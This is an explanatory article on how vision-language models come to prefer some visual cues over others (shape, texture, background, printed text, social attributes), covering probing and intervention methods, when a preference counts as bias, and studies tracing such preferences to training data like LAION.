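# Diagnosing Dataset-Driven Cue Preferences in Vision-Language Models by Probing and Intervention

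## Vision-language models, cues and the tools for examining them

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together, for example to choose a caption for a photograph or answer a question about it. Most photographs contain several clues to the right answer. A model that correctly answers "cat" could have relied on the animal's outline, its fur or the sofa it is sitting on. To find out which clues a model uses, researchers make images in which the clues conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, altered a photograph of a cat so that it kept its outline but had the skin of an elephant. They tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its top answer for the original photograph was "tabby cat", at 71.1%. For the altered one it was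 "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

ResNet-50's answer of "elephant" could have any of three explanations. Training on ImageNet may have made skin and fur a more reliable guide than outline, the network may be unable to detect a cat's outline without the fur, or it might detect the outline but not use it. Each explanation calls for a different repair. Vision-language models add a language component, which ResNet-50 lacks, and so have more places where a cue can gain or lose influence.

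### Two families of model

Contrastive models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, place pictures and captions in one space. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector v, a list of numbers. A text encoder turns a caption into a vector t of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption, and away from those of other captions. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine similarity:

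sim(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

To classify a picture, a researcher encodes one short text per candidate label and takes the label with the highest score. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to classify the repainted pictures this way in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* If all vectors have length one, the choice between cat and elephant depends only on the sign of v · (t_cat − t_elephant). However the image encoder processes the outline and the skin, they affect this choice only by moving v along the direction t_cat − t_elephant.

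A generative vision-language model writes its answer. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, describe its three usual parts:

1. The image encoder cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position and lets the patches exchange information.
2. The connector, usually a single linear layer, converts these vectors into a form that the language model can take in.
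3. The language model receives the converted patches together with the words of the question. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step.

The two families overlap because many generative models take their image encoder from CLIP or a related model. Gavrikov and colleagues gave such models a picture and a lettered list of sixteen classes, and asked for only the letter of the class that best described the picture. Comparing the probabilities of the letters for cat and elephant then shows which of the two classes the model rates as more likely.

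The language model, and usually the image encoder too, is a transformer, a stack of layers that keeps one running vector for each position in the input (a patch or a token). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks internally, write the work of layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

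where h_ℓ is the vector after the layer and h′_ℓ is the vector once the attention part has made its addition. Activations are the numbers a network computes for one particular input, such as h_ℓ or the output of Attn_ℓ. They differ from the weights, which training sets and which stay the same for every input. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work side by side. Each head moves information between positions: it compares a "query" from one position with the "keys" of others, and collects their "values" in proportion to the match. The MLP part then transforms each position separately. Because every layer adds to a running total, a researcher can subtract the contribution of a single head, let the rest of the computation go ahead and look at what happens to the answer.

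The order of the input also matters. Generative models generally place the image before the question, and each token in the language model can attend only to earlier tokens. As Liu and colleagues point out, the image's keys and values are then the same whatever the question is. The wording can change only what later tokens take from them. Even so, Gavrikov and colleagues moved the share of answers that followed shape between 49% and 72% by rewording the prompt alone. Where the image came first, this shift must have come from how later tokens in the language model used the image, because its keys and values had not changed.

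### Cues, preferences and shortcuts

A cue is a property of the input that helps to predict the answer. Cues include outline, skin, background, words written in the picture and a caption beside it. Geirhos and colleagues reserve "cue" for properties of the object and "feature" for what a network has learnt, so the elephant skin is a cue whether or not anything in the network responds to it.

A model's cue preference is the cue its outputs usually match when two cues point to different answers. When the cues are outline and surface, the common measure is the share of answers matching the outline, out of all answers that match either cue. In the 2018 experiment, this share was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

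Cue sensitivity is how well a model can use one cue by itself, and a preference score can hide it completely. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A model that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has a shape preference of 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.8. A model that scores 80% and 20% has the same preference, even though the first model can barely use either cue. A rising score is also ambiguous, because a model may look more shape-driven only because it has become much worse at using texture.

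A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. A standard example, given in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is a classifier that recognises cows on grassland but misses them on a beach because it has learned to rely on the grass. The researchers also trained a small network on images in which stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted shape. An ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same pool as the training data, contains the same coincidences and so cannot expose a shortcut.

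### Where a preference comes from

A preference is dataset-driven if the same architecture and training procedure would have produced a different preference with different training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this for ResNet-50. They repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object, and trained the same architecture on the repainted pictures. Its share of shape answers rose from 22% with the original pictures to 81%.

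*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compares the effects of training data, architecture and training objective. Milder changes to the training images (distorted colours, blur, noise and less severe cropping), together with longer training, raised ResNet-50's shape answers from 19.5% to 62.2% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changing the architecture had much less effect. A network that used attention instead of convolution, the local pattern-matching operation of these networks, gave 20.2% shape answers, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. Much of the apparent effect of the training objective also came from the images. A network trained without labels by SimCLR, a contrastive method, gave 37.0% shape answers, compared with 21.9% for the ordinary supervised network, but SimCLR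 also distorts its training images, and a supervised network given the same distortions reached 40.4%.

That does not make the other sources negligible. Geirhos and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, list four things that together determine what a network learns readily:

- Architecture can rule a cue out. The network in the star-and-moon example was fully connected, and a convolutional one could not have taken the location shortcut.
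- Training data supply the cues and their coincidences with the answer.
- The training objective affects how many cues a network takes up. The standard one for classification gives a network little reason to go on learning once a simple predictor works.
- The optimisation method, the procedure that adjusts the weights, favours simple functions, so that of two equally predictive cues the one that is easier to learn tends to win.

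The effects of data and ease of learning are hard to separate here. A network can learn to use grass as a cue for cows only if the two appear together in its training data, but their co-occurrence does not guarantee that it will.

Vision-language models add a fifth source, the later training that joins an encoder to a language model and teaches the combined model to follow instructions. When Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven generative models with their own image encoders, the share of shape answers ranged from 9.5% below the encoder's to 7.4% above it. A finished model's preference may therefore differ from its encoder's. The ResNet-50 comparison is also hard to repeat on a large vision-language model, because it means retraining the whole system on altered data. Researchers usually have to infer from several kinds of partial evidence that a preference in these models is dataset-driven.

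### Four kinds of evidence

Data studies examine the training set itself, for example by counting how often a label occurs with a given background, or how often captions mention one property and omit another. They establish which cues the data contained, but not whether the model learned to use them.

Behavioural tests establish what a model does. The researcher supplies inputs and records outputs without examining the model's internals. The repainted cat is one such test. For many commercial models, outsiders can run only behavioural tests, because they can send questions to the system but cannot inspect its activations.

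Probes address what the model encodes. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input, such as "cat outline", from the model's activations, while the model itself stays frozen. In the notation of Barez and colleagues a linear probe on layer ℓ is

ŷ = g(W h_ℓ + b)

where training fits W and b on labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable from that layer, subject to controls on what the probe might have learnt by itself.

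Interventions test what a model uses by changing its input or its activations and observing whether the answer changes. An input edit might replace the background of a photo but keep the cat. Ablation and steering edit the activations. Ablation sets a component or a direction to zero or to its average, while steering adds a direction, called a steering vector, to push the model towards some behaviour. If changing a cue, or the model's internal representation of it, changes the answer, then the answer relies on that cue. Image edits show that a cue matters, and activation edits can help to show where in the network it does.

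A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding things to read or to change. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, so their values are hard to interpret one by one. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector h as a long list z in which only a few entries, its features, are active, and then rebuilds h from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

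‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h)

Here the encoder E produces z, and the decoder D reconstructs the input from it. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and can then switch it off to see whether the answer changes. This test is needed because many features that such networks extract may have no causal effect on the answer, as Barez and colleagues warn.

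The same gap between the presence of information and its use is the central difficulty in diagnosing any cue preference from a model's internal representations. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, using the repainted pictures. Probes on its convolutional layers recovered the outline's category 77.9% of the time and the surface's category 65.6% of the time, where chance was 6.25%. But AlexNet itself named the outline's category for 19.3% of the pictures and the surface's for 32.1%, so the probe results alone would have led to the wrong diagnosis. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, since the probes trained on repainted pictures and AlexNet only on ordinary photographs, but that difference cannot easily explain why the order of the cues reverses. The probes also recovered outline less accurately from AlexNet's final layers,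 which suggests that the network discards some of that information before producing its answer.

Something similar happens in generative models. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the language models they could examine assigned nearly all their probability to one cue. In the openly available LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture category in only 17.7% of cases. They conclude that the encoder passes on both cues and the language model drops one. Their evidence that the encoder passes on both is indirect, because they infer it from how far the models' answers differ from those of their encoders. Liu and colleagues examined internal representations directly. They report that for 33.3% of the art-style questions in BLINK, a test of visual perception, the information needed for the right answer was present inside the language model but did not reach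 the output.

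## When a cue preference is a bias and when it is a useful heuristic

Calling a cue preference a bias implies that the model should weigh its cues differently, so we need a standard for how it should weigh them. One standard comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. But a spurious correlation can still be useful. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase drives both, so changing the tide would not brighten the night, but someone could still predict the tides fairly well from how bright the nights are.

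Machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal standard anyway. Bell and Wang retrieved 713 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, screened out the irrelevant and low-quality ones and added some frequently cited works, which left 287. Only 12 of these appealed to causality. Bell and Wang sorted the other objections into four "frames", and a paper could fall under more than one:

- Generalizability (44% of papers): a model should use cues that go on working in data it has not seen.
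- Relevance (36%): it should use cues that bear on the task.
- Harmfulness (28%): it should avoid cues whose use is socially or ethically harmful.
- Human-likeness (18%): it should use the cues a person would use for the same task.

The percentages describe how researchers justify their work in print. They are no guide to which standard is right.

Some cue preferences are biases under any frame, though few in vision-language models are this clear-cut. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia classifier that had learnt to look for a metal token, which radiology technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different positions, so its position indicated where the X-ray came from. The token is irrelevant to the lungs, the pattern may not hold at another hospital, no physician would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient.

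### Grass, cows and horses

If a model uses grass as a cue for "cow", whether the grass is relevant depends on the question. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the answer to a feature outside the set that someone has marked as relevant to the intended task. Its example is Waterbirds, a benchmark that asks for land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The water is spurious if the task is to sort the birds by their bodies, but their bodies are spurious if the task is to sort them by habitat. An image classifier has a fixed task, whereas a vision-language model gets a new one with every question, so the same grass is irrelevant to "What animal is this?" and central to "Is it grazing?"

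Whether the cue generalizes depends on where the next pictures come from. The survey separates correlations that exist in the world (water birds do spend more time on water) from those that data collection creates, as when only the water-bird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature. The correlation between cows and grass exists in the world, so the cue should work on many farms, though not on a beach. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely name the populations to which a cue should generalize. No correlation holds in every conceivable population, so unless researchers name one, every cue would count as a bias by this standard.

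A small calculation makes the dependence exact. Suppose that cows and horses are equally common, and that a picture shows a distant animal on grass. Its appearance is twice as likely for a horse as for a cow. In the training data, grass is three times as likely behind a cow as behind a horse. If appearance and background are independent once the animal is fixed, the odds multiply:

P(cow | appearance, grass) / P(horse | appearance, grass) = 1/1 × 1/2 × 3/1 = 3/2

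"Cow" is then the best answer, and it is correct for three in five such pictures, even though the animal looks more like a horse. A test that sets object against background would record a preference for background, and in this population the preference is sound reasoning. (Researchers have fitted Bayesian models of this kind to conflicts between pictures and text.)

Suppose the model is now used in a region where cows and horses graze the same fields. Grass no longer distinguishes them, so its ratio falls from 3:1 to 1:1, and the correct odds of cow to horse are 1:2. The model still answers "cow" and is wrong for two in three such pictures. This is a stale heuristic, because the model weighed the cue correctly for its training data but the 3:1 ratio no longer holds. After a smaller change, "cow" would still be the better guess, as long as grass favoured cows by more than 2:1.

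### Giving a cue too much weight

A model can also misjudge a cue in the very population it learnt from. To see how, write the sum in logarithms and put a weight w on the grass:

log odds(cow : horse) = log(prior odds) + log(appearance ratio) + w · log(grass ratio)

A calibrated model has w = 1. With w = 2, the model treats grass as 9:1 evidence for "cow" when the data support only 3:1. Suppose the animal's appearance favours "horse" by 4:1. The correct odds of cow to horse are 3:4, which favour "horse", but the overweighting model computes 9:4 and answers "cow". It makes the same mistake whenever appearance favours "horse" by more than 3:1 and less than 9:1, even if the association between grass and cows has not changed.

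A single picture with conflicting cues is not enough to distinguish the two failures. In the original example, with appearance at 2:1, the calibrated and overweighting models both output "cow". More data from the training population will reveal overweighting, because the model's accuracy will fall short of the best attainable, but detecting a stale heuristic requires data from the new population.

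Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, turn this idea into a measure:

bias = reliance(model) − reliance(optimal classifier)

Reliance here is how closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut, minus how closely they follow the more predictive "core" feature. A model that relies heavily on a shortcut has a bias of zero if the optimal classifier relies on it just as much. The experiments used artificial data generated from two features, so it was known how well each predicted the answer, and the optimal classifier could be worked out. They also varied how easily a network could extract each feature, for example by amplifying one. Linear models stayed close to the optimum. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer were biased towards the feature that was easier to extract, in some settings even when it was less predictive.

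The same thing happened with images when the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class. The image classifier ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, the researchers held the bird's predictive value at 99% and made the background steadily more predictive. ResNet-18's accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell far more than an optimal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy, so at least part of the preference for background on Waterbirds is overweighting. The measure is hard to apply to a large vision-language model, though, because nobody knows the optimal reliance on each cue for training data scraped from the web.

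In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study the extreme case, in which one feature fully determines the label. For example, whether a photograph shows blond hair depends only on the hair, so the optimal classifier gives every other cue zero weight. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 input values each. One value determined the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The rest were noise. On new examples, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not. Those rates imply roughly 84% accuracy on new data from the training population, where using the exact value alone would have given 100%.

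Puli and colleagues attribute the result to standard training, which pushes a linear classifier towards the smallest weights that give every training example a margin (its label times the classifier's output) of at least 1. Because the shortcut is ten times larger, a small weight on it gives nine in ten examples that margin. The classifier then fits the exceptions by memorising their noise, which doesn't help it classify new exceptions. Their proof covers only linear models, but they report the same dependence on shortcuts in neural networks.

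### Where the frames disagree

The calculation shows how far a cue can be trusted in a given population, but not whether accuracy in that population is what matters. The frames differ on that question.

Researchers usually want models to prefer shape over texture because people do. People almost always go by shape, and Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that a rule which ignores shape fails to capture object recognition as humans understand it. Bell and Wang question this reasoning because most psychological research has drawn its subjects from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and some findings on visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. They also note that developers often want a system that does better than people, for example in medical diagnosis. A more human-like preference may also reduce accuracy, as it did for the ResNet-50 trained on distorted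 images, although the distortions may have done harm in other ways. Under the generalizability frame, the better cue depends on the images, since texture works well in ordinary photographs but poorly in line drawings, which have outlines but no fur. Under the relevance frame, it depends on the question, since the outline of a vase doesn't show whether it is made of glass or clay. The harm frame has little bearing on the choice between shape and texture.

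When a model uses occupation as a cue to gender, the main issue is harm. Suppose nine in ten nurses are women, and a picture shows a masked nurse whose build and hair favour "man" by 4:1. The odds are 9/1 × 1/4, or 9:4 for "woman". A model that answers "woman" is using current rates and weighting the cues correctly. It is right for nine in thirteen such pictures, but all its mistakes are men labelled as women. Bell and Wang make a similar point about image generators that depict nurses as women and chief executives as men. These pictures match the facts, since most nurses are women and most chief executives of S&P 500 companies are men, but a critic can still fairly object that they reinforce a stereotype. The same objection applies to models that default to "man" for ambiguous figures. Showing that a model judges as people do would not answer the objection, because people stereotype too.

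Harm is also hard to judge. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women, and models that classify hair colour tend to use gender as a cue. Some researchers object because gender is a protected attribute, but Bell and Wang think this correlation is unlikely to cause significant representational harm. Automatic moderation of abusive posts is a more serious case. Abusive posts mention minority groups disproportionately often, so these mentions are an accurate cue, but a filter that uses them will also penalize innocent posts about those groups.

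A preference for foreground objects can be a bias, although it seems the safest of the four and much work on backgrounds assumes it is correct. Bell and Wang trace that assumption to the labels. They describe an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up his catch, which is labeled "tench", a kind of fish. ImageNet's thousand classes include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but neither "angler" nor "person", so only the fish's pixels count as relevant. If someone asks a vision-language model what is happening in the picture, the angler matters at least as much as the fish.

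A foreground preference can cause errors. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 misleading cues from questions that vision-language models got wrong. The largest category, at 37.1%, was "visual predominance", where the model answers about the most eye-catching thing in the scene. In one example, a figure jumping in the centre leads the model to misdescribe someone sitting in the corner.

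### Context as evidence

On the Bayesian argument, ignoring an informative cue makes answers worse, especially when the object is small, blurred or half hidden. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that pairs dog breeds with misleading backgrounds, acknowledges that people use context too. It distinguishes benign shortcuts from harmful ones, in which the cue alone is enough to trigger an answer when no such object is in the picture. In the cow example, grass may decide between two animals that the model can barely tell apart, but that calculation assumed an animal was there. For an empty meadow, the options have to include "no animal", and the absence of anything animal-shaped should then outweigh the grass.

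*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) turns a similar line into a training target. For a concept c, evidence from the object o and background z, the retrained model should satisfy

P(c | z) → 0, while P(c | o) stays about where it was

This condition is hard to dispute for the question "Is there a cow in the image?", because a background without a cow should never produce a "yes". It doesn't specify how much the background may influence the answer when the object is visible but unclear, which is when the case for using context is strongest.

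Context can bias models because they use it for much more than breaking ties. Yang and colleagues give the example of an umbrella, which can lead a model to answer that it is raining even when the picture shows sunshine. They started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, kept those where both GPT-4o and human annotators blamed a misleading cue, and generated new pictures with and without the cue. They kept a cue only if adding it cut the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. On the original pictures, all fifteen models they tested did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 40.7%. On the generated pictures, the best model scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

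Those results show that the failure is real and widely shared among models, but not that it is common. The researchers chose the pictures because a strong model had failed on them, and human annotators attributed only 194 of the 11,225 errors, under 2%, to misleading cues. GPT-4o's own first screening may have missed others.

Yang and colleagues' attempt to train models to resist such cues provides better evidence that the cues can be useful. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B on generated pictures with misleading cues and tested it on kinds of cue that were not in the training data. Its accuracy on real misleading pictures rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained even more on the misleading pictures and dropped from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions lowered accuracy by only about two points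 for Llama and one point for Qwen, so retraining itself explains little of the loss.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had been relying on shortcuts for their ordinary performance. Alternatively, because every generated training picture contained a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, the models may have learnt to distrust the obvious answer, which would be a new miscalibration in the opposite direction. On either reading, following the obvious cue usually gives the right answer on ordinary questions. However, training on misleading pictures may not always reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. Qwen fine-tuned on the real misleading pictures improved from 35.2% to 45.6% on new ones and lost no accuracy on ordinary questions, though the test set had only about 25 such pictures, so the gain is uncertain.

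### What activations leave undecided

In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained small convolutional networks to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In some of the training pictures, squares always appeared on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They then tested each network on pictures where position was unrelated to shape. When 10% to 50% of the training pictures followed the pattern, the networks were more accurate than one trained without it. At 70% accuracy fell, and at 90% it was close to chance. The researchers guess that a weak cue helps training reach a better solution, but they did not test this.

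They also compared the networks' internal representations of different pictures. At a share of 40%, where the cue was helping, pictures with similar positions already had somewhat similar representations, a pattern missing from the network trained without the cue. At 90%, where the cue was ruinous, the pattern was much clearer. Because the pattern appeared in both networks, finding it would not have shown which one the cue had harmed. Accuracy on the test set did show this, but only because the researchers had decided that position should not matter there.

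An intervention can measure how much a model relies on a cue, but the optimal reliance, which Hermann and colleagues subtract from that amount, has to come from another source. Some detection methods described in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* display the features a model relies on and let subject experts decide which are spurious. *SPELUNKA* (2026) aims to find and name spurious correlations in vision-language models without specifying a classification task. This widens the search, but the survey defines an association as spurious only relative to a task, so someone still has to specify one before calling a correlation spurious. In the example of the animal on the grass, a researcher who has located the grass signal and shown that it drives the answer "cow" would still need to know what the user asked, and whether grass favours cows by 3:1 or 1:1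 where the picture was taken.

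## Tracing preferences to the training data

In the cow and horse example, grass was three times as likely to appear behind a cow as behind a horse in the training pictures, and the model weighted the cue accordingly. For a real model, someone has to find that ratio in the training set and then show that it produced the preference. The second step is harder because developers usually train a large model on just one version of its data.

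Three research designs bear on this, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Correlation: researchers count how often a cue occurs with a word or label in the training set, and check whether the model's behaviour follows the counts. If it does, the data may have caused the preference. But most web collections contain much the same stereotypes, so the counts could also match a model that never trained on them.
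- Comparison across corpora: researchers compare finished models that trained on different data. If the preferences differ too, a stereotype common to the whole web cannot explain the difference. Something else might, because developers who choose a different corpus often change the model's size or the length of training as well.
- Retraining: researchers keep the architecture and procedure fixed and change one property of the data, as in the experiment that repainted ImageNet. Apart from chance variation between runs, any change in preference then comes from the altered data. The cost limits this design to fairly small models.

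Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a simple form of the correlational design in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. They had four CLIP models retrieve faces matching each of 374 words, such as "terrorist" and "homemaker", from a collection balanced by race and gender. For "terrorist", CLIP retrieved mostly Middle Eastern men. They then looked for examples of these biases in a large dataset used to train CLIP models and found the same stereotypes. Because this search started from the models' biases, it could not show how often the data contain a stereotype that the models did not learn.

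### Counting people in LAION-400M

A fairer test first counts what is in the whole dataset. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a public collection of web images and captions used to train several CLIP models. Their copy held about 376 million image-caption pairs, in which an object detector drew boxes around 276.8 million people. Automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones for boxes under 30 pixels on a side, so the researchers discarded those boxes and kept 199.9 million, in 107.5 million images.

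Three multimodal models labelled gender in a sample of three million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". From these, 100,000 boxes were selected, almost all with the same label from all three models, and most were used to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole collection. The classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out boxes. This overstates its accuracy, because the held-out boxes were also ones on which the models had agreed, but it still reached 95% and 90% on two other annotated datasets. Two people also checked 648 images and found that the classifier never confused men with women. It sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, so the auditing tool has cue preferences too.

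The labels for race and ethnicity are much less certain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the classifier and people was 0.638, and agreement between the two people was only 0.654.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. In images whose captions matched a search for 63 crime-related words, men's share was 57% higher than usual. The share was 51% higher than usual for people labelled as Black, 206% higher for those labelled as Middle Eastern, and 22% lower for white people.

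To see whether such imbalances reach the models, Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word they found the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and computed the share showing women. They then measured how strongly CLIP associates each category c with women:

d(c) = [mean cos(x, c) over pictures x of women − mean cos(y, c) over pictures y of men] / (standard deviation of cos(w, c) over all the pictures w)

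A straight line fitted to the data's gender shares accounted for 71% of the variation in d(c) when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and for 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. The line fit less well for the words from Hamidieh and colleagues, probably because that list includes adjectives that often describe things other than people. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the line accounted for 64% and 63% of the variation across categories in the share of women in the generated pictures.

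Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias being predictable from co-occurrence in the data. The percentage describes differences between categories, not the amount of bias in any one of them. If a model doubled every imbalance in its training data, a straight line would still fit perfectly, so a good fit cannot rule out amplification. A good fit also doesn't identify the source of the bias. The Stable Diffusion models had trained on parts of LAION-5B, a different, larger collection, yet the counts from LAION-400M predicted their bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. The researchers expected this because the two collections should contain similar concepts, but it means the fit cannot separate the effect of one collection from that of stereotypes both share.

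The remaining 30–40% may have several causes. Associations may spread indirectly, as when a word seldom appears with pictures of women but often appears with another word that does. The optimisation method and the order of the training examples may also strengthen or weaken an imbalance, but Girrbach and colleagues note that testing this would require training CLIP from scratch. They tried curved fits instead of straight lines, which improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the category words occurred with pictures of people who were not white.

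### Comparing models trained on different data

If training data affect bias, CLIP models trained on different datasets should have different biases, even when their architectures are similar. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues tested this on 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). The models covered 26 datasets and 55 architectures, and ranged from about 100 million to 5 billion parameters.

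They measured bias with embedding association tests, which adapt a psychological test of people's implicit associations. Each test compares two groups of items, X and Y, by how close their vectors lie to a set A of pleasant items and a set B of unpleasant ones. For each item w,

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

and the size of the bias is

d = [mean s(w) over X − mean s(w) over Y] / (standard deviation of s(w) over X and Y)

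Two of the comparisons were flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons. The others were European Americans against African Americans, women against men, and young people against old people. A positive d means that the model associates the first group more strongly with pleasantness, as people usually do. There were 26 tests, with pictures or words on either side, and 79% of the 3,406 results were positive.

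The researchers then fitted a regression to predict d from the dataset, architecture, model size and dataset size. Only the dataset had a significant effect. They used CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-caption pairs, as the baseline because its makers had removed names and other mentions of social groups from the captions. Models trained on LAION data scored 0.333 higher than those trained on CC12M. The largest difference, 0.608, was for models trained on DFN, a dataset whose pairs a neural network had selected to improve performance.

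That is better evidence than a correlation within one dataset, because a stereotype found everywhere on the web could not produce these differences. But it doesn't show that filtering for performance makes models more prejudiced. The regression pooled all the tests, so a stronger association between flowers and pleasantness also raises a dataset's score. The significance tests compared each family of datasets only with CC12M, not with the other families. Datasets were not assigned to models at random, so DFN models may also differ from the rest in ways the regression did not include. The null result for architecture is limited too, because only 17 of the 131 models had convolutional image encoders.

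The same caution applies to the link with performance, because accuracy and social bias do not generally rise together. Ghate and colleagues report that bias often correlates with accuracy on a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, but nearly all of these come from the flower and instrument tests, where they range from 0.44 to 0.82. A model that represents images and words well could be expected to associate flowers with pleasantness more than insects. Of the tests about people, only race with pictures on both sides gave a positive correlation, of 0.35. The gender tests gave two negative correlations, −0.51 and −0.27, so the more accurate models leaned less towards women, or more towards men. Most of the other correlations for race and age were not significant.

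Model size and dataset size had no significant effect in this comparison, although an earlier study of nine CLIP models had found less bias with more data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), a later paper, examines which pretraining choices produce less biased models. Its title is consistent with the larger study's finding about size.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

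Retraining can settle what these comparisons leave open, at least for small models. For example, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP's tendency to respond to text in images in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They ran a text-recognition program over LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, and found text in 54.6% of the images. Typical cases are book covers, posters and advertisements, whose captions often repeat the title or slogan. Of all the caption words, 15.4% exactly matched a word printed in the image, and 30.5% matched when near misses were included to allow for recognition errors.

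A model can match such a caption to its picture by reading, without recognising anything else in the image. The collection's filtering favours these pairs, because its makers kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.28. When Lin and colleagues erased the text from images that contained it, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control, they erased areas of the same images where other, randomly chosen images had text, which lowered the average only to 0.326. CLIP's ability to read text therefore influenced which pairs went into the dataset that was used to train later models. In CC12M, whose makers did not use CLIP to select pairs, only 16.8% of caption words matched text in the image, even counting near misses, though the two collections differ in other ways too.

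Lin and colleagues then trained new CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B, using the same settings each time. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, each trained on three million pairs.

| Training subset | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% |
| No text in any image | 22.8% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% |
| Text in every image, none of it repeated in the caption | 19.3% |
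| Text in every image, repeating at least 30% of the caption's words | 3.1% |
| Text in every image, repeating all of the caption's words | 1.2% |

In the fourth row, every image contained text but the captions did not repeat it, and the text did almost no harm. The damage therefore came from captions that repeated the printed words, which let the model solve the training task by reading alone. Transformer encoders showed the same pattern.

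Training on text-heavy images also made the models better at matching a picture of a word to the word itself. Further raising the proportion of caption words that appeared in the image did not strengthen this ability, possibly because captions that consist entirely of printed words tend to be short. BLIP, a model that can also answer questions, was pretrained on pairs in which the image repeated at least half the caption. It then correctly answered 19.6% of the questions in TextVQA, a test that requires reading, compared with 15.4% after pretraining on a random sample. However, its accuracy on VQAv2, which asks about ordinary photographs, fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. When BLIP was pretrained on images containing text that the captions did not repeat, it scored 14.0% on TextVQA and 71.1% on VQAv2.

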